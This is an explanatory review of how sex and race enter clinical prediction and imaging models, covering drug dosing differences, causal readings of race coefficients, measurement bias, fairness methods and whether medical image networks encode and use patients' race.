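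Many people took the decision as proof that ignoring sex had endangered women for two decades. Women do have higher blood levels of the drug, about 45% higher than men's after the same dose, according to its label. Body weight probably accounts for part of this difference. If blood levels depended only on weight, a woman of 77 kg would have a level 17% higher than a man of 90 kg. The rest may come from differences in how quickly men and women break the drug down.

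Whether zolpidem impairs women more than men is less certain. David Greenblatt, Jerold Harmatz and Thomas Roth (2019) reviewed the evidence and found that laboratory and road tests did not consistently show greater impairment in women at equal doses. They argued that a 5 mg dose might leave some women with untreated insomnia, which also makes driving dangerous. But road tests usually have few participants, so they can easily miss a sex difference. The European regulator reviewed zolpidem in 2014 and kept 10 mg as the usual adult dose for both sexes.

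The FDA's caution was reasonable, because a crash can be fatal and a doctor can raise a woman's dose if 5 mg does not work. But sex was a crude way to decide who needed a lower dose. On the old dose, 85% of women in the FDA's data were below the worrying level, and a few men were above it. Because the advice for men is softer, a small man who clears the drug slowly may still get 10 mg. Starting everyone at 5 mg would avoid this without requiring doctors to work out why the sexes differ.

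### Side effects and patterns of prescribing

Ghassemi and Nsoesie, who want developers to recognise bias in medical data, write that women often have higher drug levels than men after the same dose. They suggest this helps explain why women had worse side effects in "more than 90%" of adverse drug event cases. They also repeat the common overstatement of the catheterisation study, that doctors were "much less likely" to refer Black patients.

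The 90% figure appears to come from a 2020 review by Irving Zucker and Brian Prendergast, and it is a percentage of drugs, not patients. The review covered 86 drugs, most of which reached higher levels in women than in men. Of the drugs that did and had usable data on side effects, 96% had more reported side effects in women. Zucker and Prendergast took this as evidence that doctors often give women too high a dose. Some doses probably are too high, but the number of reports also depends on how many women and men take a drug and how often they report problems. If two million women and one million men take a drug that harms 1% of either sex, it will harm 20,000 women and 10,000 men.

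In 2023 Tamara Rushovich and colleagues adjusted for rates of drug use and argued that these rates explained a good part of the apparent sex disparity in reported side effects. American women use more prescription drugs than men and see doctors more often, which also gives them more chances to report side effects. These differences reflect gender as well as sex.

A 2001 report by the US General Accounting Office examined ten drugs that manufacturers had withdrawn since 1997 and found that eight posed greater risks to women. Four may have harmed more women than men simply because doctors prescribed them more often to women. The other four harmed more women even though both sexes used them widely, and three of those could cause a dangerous heart rhythm called torsades de pointes.

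It is well established that some drugs cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, more often in women than in men. In 1993 Raj Makkar and colleagues found that about 70% of 332 published cases linked to heart drugs were in women, a much larger share than women's use of the drugs would predict. Women's hearts also take longer on average to recharge between beats, and these drugs lengthen that interval further. In an experiment published in 2000, Rebecca Benton and colleagues gave one such drug, quinidine, to healthy men and women. The interval lengthened more in the women at the same blood level, so differences in prescribing, reporting, body weight or dose could not explain the result.

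Trials of desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine production at night, also support different doses for women and men. Women responded to lower doses than men and were more prone to a dangerous fall in blood sodium. When the FDA approved a low-dose tablet in 2018, it set the women's dose at half the men's. Researchers had compared the drug's benefit and its main harm between the sexes, which nobody had done adequately for zolpidem before the FDA changed zolpidem's dose.

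## What does a coefficient for race or sex mean, and should a model use one?

A coefficient for sex or race is the weight a formula gives to that entry in the record. Researchers cannot assign people a sex or race as they assigned doses of desmopressin, so the coefficient comes from comparing people who also differ in many other ways. It may reflect differences in their bodies, living conditions or medical care, or errors in the data. Developers need to know which before they decide whether to use the coefficient.

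### Whether race can be a cause

*Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) starts the debate from the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 claim that there is "no causation without manipulation". Holland argued that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can have an effect. On this view race, unlike a drug, has no effect, because no experimenter can give it to one patient and withhold it from another. Others, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it in practice, just as the Moon causes tides although nobody can move it.

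Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, call the dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause "something of a storm in a teacup" for epidemiology. They think it would be strange to deny that either can be a cause in a general sense. The difficulty begins with numerical claims, such as that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. The number could differ depending on whether they would have had different genes, different parents or a different neighbourhood, and from what age.

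Daniel and colleagues add that epidemiologists rarely need that number. They usually want to know whether a treatment or hazard affects groups differently, what would reduce an inequality, or how people react to someone's perceived race. For example, when a British committee revised the advice on safe drinking, it examined the harm that alcohol does to men and to women, which did not require knowing the effect of sex itself. It recommended the same limit for both.

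In 2014, Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson worked out how to interpret a race coefficient as a measure of inequality without assuming that race can be changed. Suppose a regression of death rates on race also adjusts for income. They read the remaining race coefficient as the inequality that would be left if Black people had the same incomes as White people, and the drop in the coefficient after adding income as the part that equal incomes would remove. Only income has to be changeable, but its link with death must be causal and free of confounding. In their reply to critics, *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2014), they stress that the meaning also depends on when income was measured. If the researcher adjusts for family income in childhood, the remaining coefficient still includes the effects of later discrimination at school and work. Adjusting for adult income removes much of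 those effects, because the discrimination has already affected what people earn.

Another approach is to study the effects of perceived race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose that treatment starts when a decision-maker perceives someone's race. Earlier events can then be confounders, and later ones can be consequences. The 1999 catheterisation experiment, which used filmed actors, fits this design. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes such experiments as the ones researchers have accepted as well defined. They can show how doctors treat Black patients, but not why a disease is more common among Black patients.

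Sen and Wasow (2016) combine these ideas in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. They regard race as a collection of elements, which might include skin colour, accent, neighbourhood and ancestry, and propose two kinds of study. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a face or a name. The other estimates the effect of an element that can change, within a single racial group. A kidney researcher could, for instance, compare Black patients who have different amounts of muscle.

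#### The objection that the parts do not come apart

Some of the traits bundled into race or sex may be part of what the category is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) illustrate this with Catholicism in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Someone might try to estimate the direct effect of being Catholic by holding constant Sunday Mass, the authority of the pope and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic can reject any of these, but if the whole Church dropped them, little of what people now mean by "Catholic" would be left to have an effect. Mass and the pope help constitute Catholicism rather than cause it, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule.

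Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize an assumption called modularity, which says that changing one arrow in a causal diagram leaves the rest unchanged. A standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. The usual diagram is sex → department → admission, with a second arrow directly from sex to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially. In their view, removing that association would change the category being studied.

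Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the argument to perception in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. A decision-maker who reads a typically Black name may also form beliefs about the person's income and criminal record. They argue that researchers have to decide whether such beliefs are part of perceiving race or confounders to remove. When the aim is to measure discrimination, that decision depends on a view of what fair treatment requires, which researchers cannot get from the data.

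This is a good reason to distrust any single number described as "the effect of race". It is a weaker objection to narrower medical questions, because a laboratory can switch from creatinine to cystatin C, and a hospital can buy better oximeters, without changing what race means. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement because the conditions for inferring that race is a cause often fail. Developers of clinical models can usually accept that, since they need to find out what produces the coefficient and can do so without deciding whether to call race a cause.

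### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of a feature includes every causal pathway from it to the outcome. A direct effect is the part that does not pass through a chosen mediator, and an indirect effect is the part that does. Let Y(g, m) be a person's outcome in group g with the mediator at m, let M(g) be the mediator's value in that group, and let E stand for an average. Then

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

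natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The second line changes the group but keeps the mediator at the value it would have had without that change, and the third changes the mediator but not the group. A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at the same value for everyone, as if all applicants to Berkeley had to apply to the mathematics department. For the reasons above, anyone who uses race as g has to say what a change of race would involve.

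One regression can contain several of these effects. Medical papers often describe the patients in their first table and list all the coefficients of a regression in the second. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading every coefficient in that second table as the same kind of effect. Their example regression estimates the effect of HIV infection on stroke risk, adjusting for smoking and age. They assume that smoking and age affect both HIV and stroke, and that age also affects smoking.

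- The coefficient for HIV is a total effect, because the model adjusts for both confounders and for nothing that HIV causes.
- The coefficient for smoking is a direct effect. It leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by raising the risk of HIV infection.
- The coefficient for age leaves out even more, namely everything that runs through smoking or HIV.

If some unrecorded factor leads people both to smoke and to have strokes, the HIV coefficient is still right, because adjusting for smoking blocks that route. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the unrecorded factor. The age coefficient is also biased, because smoking is a collider between age and that factor. A model can therefore estimate its main effect correctly even when all its other coefficients are misleading. Westreich and Greenland advise researchers to fit a separate model for each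 total effect they want to report. A later paper, *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, illustrates the problem with data on nearly three million Californian births and says that reporting several effects from one model remains common.

Tables of regression results often list race and sex as background variables. If a drug study adjusts for race, income and blood pressure and reports an odds ratio of 1.3 for Black patients, that number is at best the association that remains after removing the pathways through income and blood pressure. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes the epidemiologists Jay Kaufman and Richard Cooper, who warn that social and bodily measurements taken later in life are affected by race in a racially stratified society. Adjusting for them can hide part of an inequality. If researchers measure social position badly,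 the coefficient for race can instead be too large.

### When a badly measured exposure looks like biology

Suppose that polluted air reaches 60% of the people in group A and 20% of those in group B. The risk of a lung disease is 20% for anyone who breathes it and 5% for anyone who does not, whatever the group. The overall risks are then

group A: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

group B: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

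The gap of 6 percentage points is entirely an indirect effect, because group affects the outcome only through exposure. Among people with the same true exposure, the outcome would not differ between the groups.

Real records are less exact. Suppose a questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of exposed people and 80% of unexposed people in both groups. In group A, it will label 480 of the 600 exposed people as exposed, along with 80 of the 400 unexposed people.

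| Per 1,000 people in each group | Group A | Group B | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 140 cases (14%) | 80 cases (8%) | 1.75 |
| Recorded as exposed | 100 cases among 560 (17.9%) | 40 among 320 (12.5%) | 1.4 |
| Recorded as unexposed | 40 cases among 440 (9.1%) | 40 among 680 (5.9%) | 1.5 |

After adjustment for recorded exposure, people in group A still appear about 40% to 50% more likely to fall ill, because 86% of those recorded as exposed in group A really are exposed, compared with half in group B. Between 3.9 and 4.4 of the original 6 points remain, depending on how the researcher weights the two rows. A paper could truthfully report that the difference "persisted after adjustment for air pollution", and readers might wrongly attribute the remainder to biology. Part of the unexplained racial gap in lung function could arise in the same way.

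To fix this, a researcher can check how accurate the exposure measurement is, for example by putting air monitors in a sample of homes, and then adjust the estimate for the error rate. Adding more background variables of the same quality would not reliably correct the estimate.

### Whether a model should use race

In this invented population, group helps predict risk even though it has no direct effect. A model that uses only the questionnaire, trained on equal numbers of people from the two groups, predicts a risk of 15.9% for those recorded as exposed and 7.1% for the rest. If doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 8%, 440 people in group A go untreated although their actual risk is 9.1%. A model that also uses group predicts the correct average risk for each cell of the table, so these people get treatment.

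The main argument for including race is that a model that omits it can be badly calibrated within groups, and the group whose risk it underestimates misses out on care. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2022 that extra information about risk cannot make a doctor's best decision worse for patients on average, so omitting race can only harm them or make no difference. His argument assumes that the estimates are accurate and that doctors use them only for the patient's benefit.

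In 2024 Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found a real case much like the example above when they studied the prediction of colorectal cancer among 77,836 American adults. A family history of cancer was a weaker predictor for Black participants, and the researchers suggest that their family history records are less reliable. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

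But a gain in calibration can bring only a small gain in health. Researchers often measure the value of a model by its net benefit, which counts the cases it selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for needless treatments. A threshold of 8% implies that treating one case is worth 92 / 8 = 11.5 needless treatments, so

net benefit = cases treated − people treated needlessly / 11.5

| What the model uses (2,000 people) | People treated | Cases among them | Net benefit |
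|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 880 | 140 | 76 |
| Questionnaire and group | 1,320 | 180 | 81 |
| True exposure | 800 | 160 | 104 |

Adding group raises the net benefit by about 5, while measuring the exposure properly raises it by about 29. The first gain is small because the people whose treatment changes have risks close to 8%, where treatment does little more good than harm. Madison Coots and colleagues found the same pattern in models of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving out race made the predictions noticeably worse calibrated, but at least 95% of people would have received the same decision, and most of those whose decision would have changed were near the threshold.

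*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) applies a fuller version of this reasoning to UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. Confirming an infection quickly means taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The calculator recommends using a catheter if the estimated risk is at least 2%, and giving antibiotics if the risk after the urine test is at least 5%. The 2018 version used race and gave Black children lower risk estimates. The 2022 version replaced race with earlier infections and the duration of the fever.

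The new version came closer to detecting infections equally well in Black and other children. Among 112 Black children, it added a catheter recommendation for 27 and withdrew one for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35. Anderson and colleagues then estimated each version's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Expected utility barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. They conclude that fairer predictions may not lead to fairer outcomes.

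That conclusion needs some caution. The difference in expected utility between the racial groups fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. The paper reports this change as statistically insignificant (P = 0.44), but the standard deviation it gives for the change, 0.0027, would normally make it significant. It also bases its utilities on what an insurer or patient might pay, and money was a poor measure of need in the cost-based risk score. The developers added two other predictors when they removed race, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing it. It does suggest that they could remove race from this calculator without a large overall loss.

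#### The case against

Were, Li and colleagues point out in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* that definitions of race differ between countries and change over time. The 2024 revision of the American categories, for example, added "Middle Eastern or North African", so a patient recorded as White in the training data may now belong to a group for which the model has no coefficient. Were and colleagues accept some uses of race, because including it can reveal unequal outcomes that need attention, but they want developers to establish what it represents in each model.

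A race coefficient can also carry the results of past neglect into new predictions. Whether this does harm depends on how the prediction is used. Patients with a higher predicted risk get extra help if the hospital uses the model to assign nurses, but they may not get an operation if surgeons use it to choose whom to treat. The old childbirth calculator could disadvantage patients in a similar way.

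A more direct measurement than race is often available. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) suggests that measures of social deprivation can be better than race at representing the factors a race coefficient stands in for, and it mentions postcodes as a possible proxy. But in segregated American cities a postcode also reveals a good deal about race, and rich and poor people can share one, so using postcodes may bring back the original problem in a form that is harder to see. Cystatin C is a better example of a replacement because it measures kidney function more directly.

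If developers can directly measure what race stands in for, they should use that measurement and check whether race still adds anything. If they cannot, and leaving out race would make doctors miss treatable disease in a disadvantaged group, the case for temporarily including it is fairly strong. The case is weak if including race would reduce a group's access to care and nobody knows why race is associated with the outcome. Developers need race data to test any model, even one that does not use race. Removing race from the inputs does not guarantee that it has no influence, because other features can reveal it.

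### Why the case for sex is different

Sex belongs in a clinical model more often than race does, because many diseases and drug responses depend on organs, hormones or body size, and the categories "male" and "female" vary less between countries than racial categories do. When UTICalc's developers removed race, they kept a predictor that separates girls and uncircumcised boys from circumcised boys. This predictor has a known mechanism, since anatomy affects how easily bacteria reach the bladder. The current kidney equation also keeps sex.

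The mechanism still has to fit the decision. Gorenshtein and colleagues contrast two ways of using sex when a woman has chest pain. Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to report breathlessness or nausea as well, so it makes sense for a model to use these symptoms. Doctors have also attributed women's pain to psychological causes, and a model that reproduces those judgments would miss heart attacks. Both patterns would appear in the data as an association with sex.

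Lupus, an immune disease that mostly affects women, presents the same problem in reverse. *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors were less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with identical symptoms. A model trained on recorded diagnoses will correctly learn that lupus is rarer in men, but it will exaggerate the difference because doctors miss a larger share of the cases in men.

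A more direct variable can sometimes replace sex too, such as body weight for some drug doses or a list of the patient's organs for cancer screening. Like a coefficient for race, a coefficient for sex can reflect how society treats people, but researchers can more often identify and measure a biological pathway for sex.

### Allowing some pathways and blocking others

Path-specific fairness tries to build this distinction into the training of a model. The developer draws a causal diagram, decides which pathways from race or sex to the outcome are acceptable, and estimates how much of the model's prediction runs along each. Training then minimises something like

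prediction error + λ × size of the effect along the blocked pathways

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary model.

Kashyap and colleagues tested several such methods on models of four diseases. Three models used records from a New York hospital system with about 5.3 million patients, and the fourth used insurance data from Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. The researchers sorted all variables into four groups: race or gender, the outcome, confounders such as the number of visits, and everything else in the clinical record, which they treated as mediators. They then compared the direct effects of race or gender in the recorded diagnoses with those in an ordinary model's predictions.

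| Disease predicted | Comparison | In recorded diagnoses | In the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men with women | 0.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Lupus | Men with women | −0.2 points | −3.8 points |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black with White patients | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Schizophrenia | Black with White patients | 1.8 points | 12.0 points |

The models seem to have exaggerated every difference, perhaps partly because of how the researchers turned predicted risks into a yes or no. They chose the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. For a rare disease, such a cut-off flags many more people than will fall ill, which makes any gap between groups larger in percentage points.

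No method worked best for all four diseases. For heart attacks, one method removed the direct effect of gender and lowered the AUC only from 0.812 to 0.809, but a large indirect effect of about 11 points remained. For diabetes, removing both the direct and indirect effects of race lowered the AUC to 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model. Some simple methods, such as dropping the features that differed most between groups, did at least as well as the causal ones.

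Removing race and gender from the inputs gave the best AUC for lupus, 0.726, yet the estimated direct effect of gender more than doubled, to −8.9 points. Gender cannot directly affect the output of a model that doesn't use it as an input, once all the model's inputs are held fixed. The likely explanation is that Kashyap and colleagues estimated the effects with a reduced set of clinical features, so gender differences in the omitted features looked like a direct effect. The estimates therefore depend on which mediators the analyst includes.

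They also depend on the diagram. Kashyap and colleagues put the number of visits among the confounders, as a stand-in for access to care and trust in doctors. If racism makes it harder for Black patients to see a doctor, the number of visits is a mediator, and the analysis counts part of the harm as confounding. Because the diagram puts all clinical features in one box, the method cannot allow a pathway through genes while blocking one through biased diagnoses. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic objection, that the pathways may not be separable at all.

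#### Sickle cell disease and pain relief

In sickle cell disease, how a developer draws the causal diagram can determine whether a model keeps the link between race and the disease. Ancestry affects both a person's recorded race and whether they inherit the gene, so the diagram is recorded race ← ancestry → gene → disease. The link is formally spurious because recorded race doesn't cause the disease, but it can still help a doctor decide whom to test. A method that penalises spurious links would weaken it. If the developer instead treats genes as mediators of race, the same link becomes an indirect effect, which the developer can choose to allow. Adding a blood test result to the model avoids the problem, because race then adds almost nothing to the prediction.

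Blocking the direct pathway from race to treatment may not remove bias from a model for pain relief. Suppose that 80% of Black patients and 80% of White patients in an emergency department have severe pain, but nurses record it for only 60% of those Black patients and 90% of those White patients. If doctors give strong painkillers to everyone with severe pain on record, 48% of Black patients and 72% of White patients get them. Race has no direct effect on treatment after adjusting for recorded pain, so a developer who treats recorded pain as an acceptable mediator will approve a model that reproduces the whole 24-percentage-point gap. To prevent this, someone has to know that the pain records are biased.

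### Six questions about a feature

Gorenshtein and colleagues propose questions for deciding whether a feature such as race should be allowed to influence a particular recommendation. They answer some of these questions for sickle cell disease and pain treatment, and the other answers below follow from how they define the questions.

| Question | Race as a reason to test for sickle cell disease | Race as a reason to give less pain relief |
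|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: can anyone name how the feature affects the outcome? | Yes, an inherited form of haemoglobin, for which race is a loose marker | No, only false beliefs about Black patients |
| Counterfactual survival: would the link persist without discriminatory care? | Yes | No |
| Substitutability: is there a more direct measure? | Yes, family history or a blood test, which race may prompt but not replace | Yes, the patient's own account of the pain |
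| Specificity: if the mechanism requires a finding about this patient, do the staff have it? | Not until the test result arrives, so race cannot justify treatment | No |
| Anchoring: does a guideline or a published estimate support the difference? | Yes, studies of how common the disease is | No, only past practice |
| Direction of harm: does the feature add care or withhold it, and which mistake is worse? | It adds a test, and missing the disease is worse than testing needlessly | It withholds treatment and leaves patients in pain |

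The answers are not combined into a score, because a high mark on one question should not cancel a failure on another. A panel of clinicians, epidemiologists and local managers would answer the first three questions. Medical societies would supply the guidelines, and patients would help judge specificity and harm. If the answers conflict, the software should show the doctor that the feature influenced its recommendation, and should not act on that influence.

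The specificity question guards against treating a group's average as a fact about one person. Depression is more common among gay people, partly because of discrimination, but that does not justify referring a gay man with a broken wrist to a psychiatrist. Who is harmed can also depend on how race is used. If doctors used race to decide whom not to test for sickle cell disease, they would miss patients with Mediterranean or Indian ancestry who carry the gene.

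Like path-specific fairness, the rubric relies on people being able to work out why an association exists. To answer the question about discriminatory care, a panel must imagine a world nobody has observed, and two panels with different causal diagrams could give different answers. One advantage of the rubric is that panels must write down their reasons, so others can challenge them. Gorenshtein and colleagues present it as a proposal and have not tested whether panels agree or patients benefit.

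The answer is fairly clear for the lung disease in groups A and B. The association has a mechanism, polluted air, and would persist if discriminatory care ended because the pollution would remain. But group is only a proxy for exposure. The model may therefore use group to raise the estimated risk and prompt a better measurement, such as one from an air monitor in the patient's home. Once that measurement is available, the model should rely on it instead.

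## Do image and language models use a patient's race or sex in their answers?

The old childbirth calculator had visible terms for race and ethnicity, so its developers knew what to remove. Neural networks that read X-rays and language models that read case notes have no such terms, but both can pick up a patient's race or sex from their input. A network computes numbers from its input, called features, and its last layer turns them into an answer. If a second program can recover race from the features, researchers say that the network encodes race. A model can encode race or sex without using it in its clinical answers.

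### Recognising race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. On images from collections not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan.

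| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size combined | Predict race from all of these, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Different diseases | Use the network only on X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
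| Denser bones | Remove the information about bone density from the X-rays | 0.95–0.96 for Black patients |

No part of the image was essential either. The network usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray, and it still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location could also recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that none of these factors alone explained the result, although a combination of them and others might explain part of it.

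They also assumed that staff at two of the hospitals took X-rays the same way regardless of the patient's race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) casts doubt on this, reporting that technical settings, such as contrast and how much of the body is in view, affected the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. Correcting for the technical differences, without using any demographic information, also reduced a racial gap in missed disease. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether pixel brightness could reveal race without any anatomy. They counted how often each shade of grey occurred, ignoring where it appeared, and the counts still predicted race better than chance.

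Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution, but they predicted race less accurately, and not reliably on the videos from the other institution. The experiments suggested that the networks were recognising other characteristics that differed between racial groups in those hospitals. Acquisition settings and confounders therefore explain some of the networks' ability to recognise race, but nobody has fully explained the X-ray results.

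### Encoding without use

If a network can be trained to recognise race, a network trained to detect disease might also learn to recognise it. The usual test is to freeze the disease network, remove its last layer and train a new last layer to predict race from the same features. Gichoya and colleagues used this test and found that the features of disease networks contained information about race.

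That does not show that the disease network used race. A network could, for example, reduce each X-ray to two numbers, u and v, and report fluid around the lungs when u + v is high. A patient with u = 3 and v = 1 and a patient with u = 1 and v = 3 both score 4, so the network gives the same answer for both. But if u is usually larger than v in Black patients and smaller in White patients, a new layer that calculates u − v can tell the two groups apart.

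*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the usual test to networks that had no opportunity to link race with disease, and showed that the test proves little. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two in a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

| Where the features came from | White | Asian | Black |
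|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Network trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random settings | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The new layer predicted race from the third network's features as well as it did from the disease networks' features, even though the third network had never processed a medical image. The layer learns to find race in the features whether or not the original network used that information. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the original network used race, although failure would be evidence that it did not, since a network cannot use information its features do not contain.

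Glocker and colleagues also re-examined a racial gap in underdiagnosis, the error of classifying a sick patient as healthy, reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. On X-rays from Boston, their own network made this error for 25% of Black patients' abnormal images and 19% of White patients'. The Black patients were younger on average and more often had normal X-rays. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups had the same ages and disease rates, the error rates were 21% and 20%. The gap therefore came mostly from these differences between the groups, not from the network making more errors on Black patients than on similar White patients. But the hospital's actual patients do differ in these ways, so a single cut-off for everyone would still miss more disease in Black patients.

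Resampling did not narrow the gap between Black and White patients in the detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Before resampling, the network detected it in 79% of affected Black patients' images and 84% of affected White patients' images. After resampling, the figures were 80% and 85%. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network relied on race, but statistical tests did show some association between race and its scores for effusion. Label errors could also explain the gap, and resampling cannot correct them.

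### When a correction fails at another hospital

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the finding to detect, the patient attribute and the training method. They measured how strongly each network encoded the attribute and its fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the network missed disease.

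The networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising a normal X-ray, 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This suggests that the networks were using these attributes as shortcuts, but it is not conclusive, because a training setting that strengthens the encoding of age could also change the errors in some other way.

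Some training methods closed the gaps on new images from Boston. One gives more weight to the groups in which the network does worst. Another penalises the network for encoding the attribute, as Janizek and Erion did with the direction of the X-ray beam. When detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected networks removed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. But when recognising normal X-rays, networks with smaller gaps in errors tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so a predicted risk of 20% was less likely to correspond to the same actual risk in both groups.

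The corrections were also unreliable elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside collections and found that those with a higher AUC in Boston consistently did better there too. Fairness did not carry over in the same way. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five showed the opposite pattern, with networks that were fairer in Boston being less fair outside it, and three more showed only a weak positive relationship. The gap at a new hospital has two parts:

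gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change in one group's error rate − change in the other's)

A correction made at the old hospital deals with the first part. The second depends on the new hospital's patients, machines and labels, which may affect the groups differently. For example, one network trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays had almost the same error rate for men and women there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

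Across 42 comparisons, the networks that encoded the least about the attribute were fairer on average in the outside collections than the networks with the smallest gap in the original data. They are therefore the better choice when developers have no data from the new hospital. There is less evidence for race than for age or sex, because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, recommends that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients.

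### The shortcut test

Yang and colleagues compared networks that happened to encode an attribute to different degrees. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed the encoding deliberately, which makes for stronger evidence. Their main example was age in the detection of pleural effusion, and the test has five steps:

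1. Train a network to detect the disease, and give it a second output that predicts age from the same features.
2. Repeat the training many times while changing the influence of the age output. A positive setting makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one pushes the network to discard it.
3. Freeze each network and train a new layer to recover age, to check that the encoding really varied over a wide range.
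4. Measure how well each network detects the disease and how much its error rates differ with age.
5. Check whether the differences in error rates grow as the encoding gets stronger.

If the gap changes with how much information about age the features contain, the network was probably using age as a shortcut. Otherwise, the gap probably has another cause. To see whether this test worked, Brown and colleagues removed some patients from the training data to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker. They trained 125 networks on each version of the data, five at each of 25 settings.

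| Training data | Patients with effusion were older by | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Link removed | About 0 | None detected |

The test responded as it should. The strength of the encoding alone would have been a poor guide to how much error rates varied with age. Among networks whose features could be used to predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the stronger link.

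Brown and colleagues then applied the test to race in networks that detect enlarged hearts. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer versions detected the disease as well as the original did, so the original seems to have been using race without any improvement in detection.

A network for skin conditions gave the opposite result. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other conditions. The network's features contained a lot of information about age, and the network missed acne more often in older patients. But this gap between age groups did not clearly shrink when the features contained less information about age (P = 0.07). Acne may look different in older skin, or the network may have had too few older patients to learn from. More images of older patients might solve either problem, but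 removing age from the features would not.

#### When the attribute is also linked to the disease

The test is harder to interpret when an attribute is a real risk factor. Older people more often have enlarged hearts, partly because of years of high blood pressure. They may also be X-rayed in bed more often, with the image taken from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A network that discards information about age can no longer use either association. If it then becomes fairer but less accurate, the test cannot show how much of the lost accuracy came from the real risk and how much from the patient's position.

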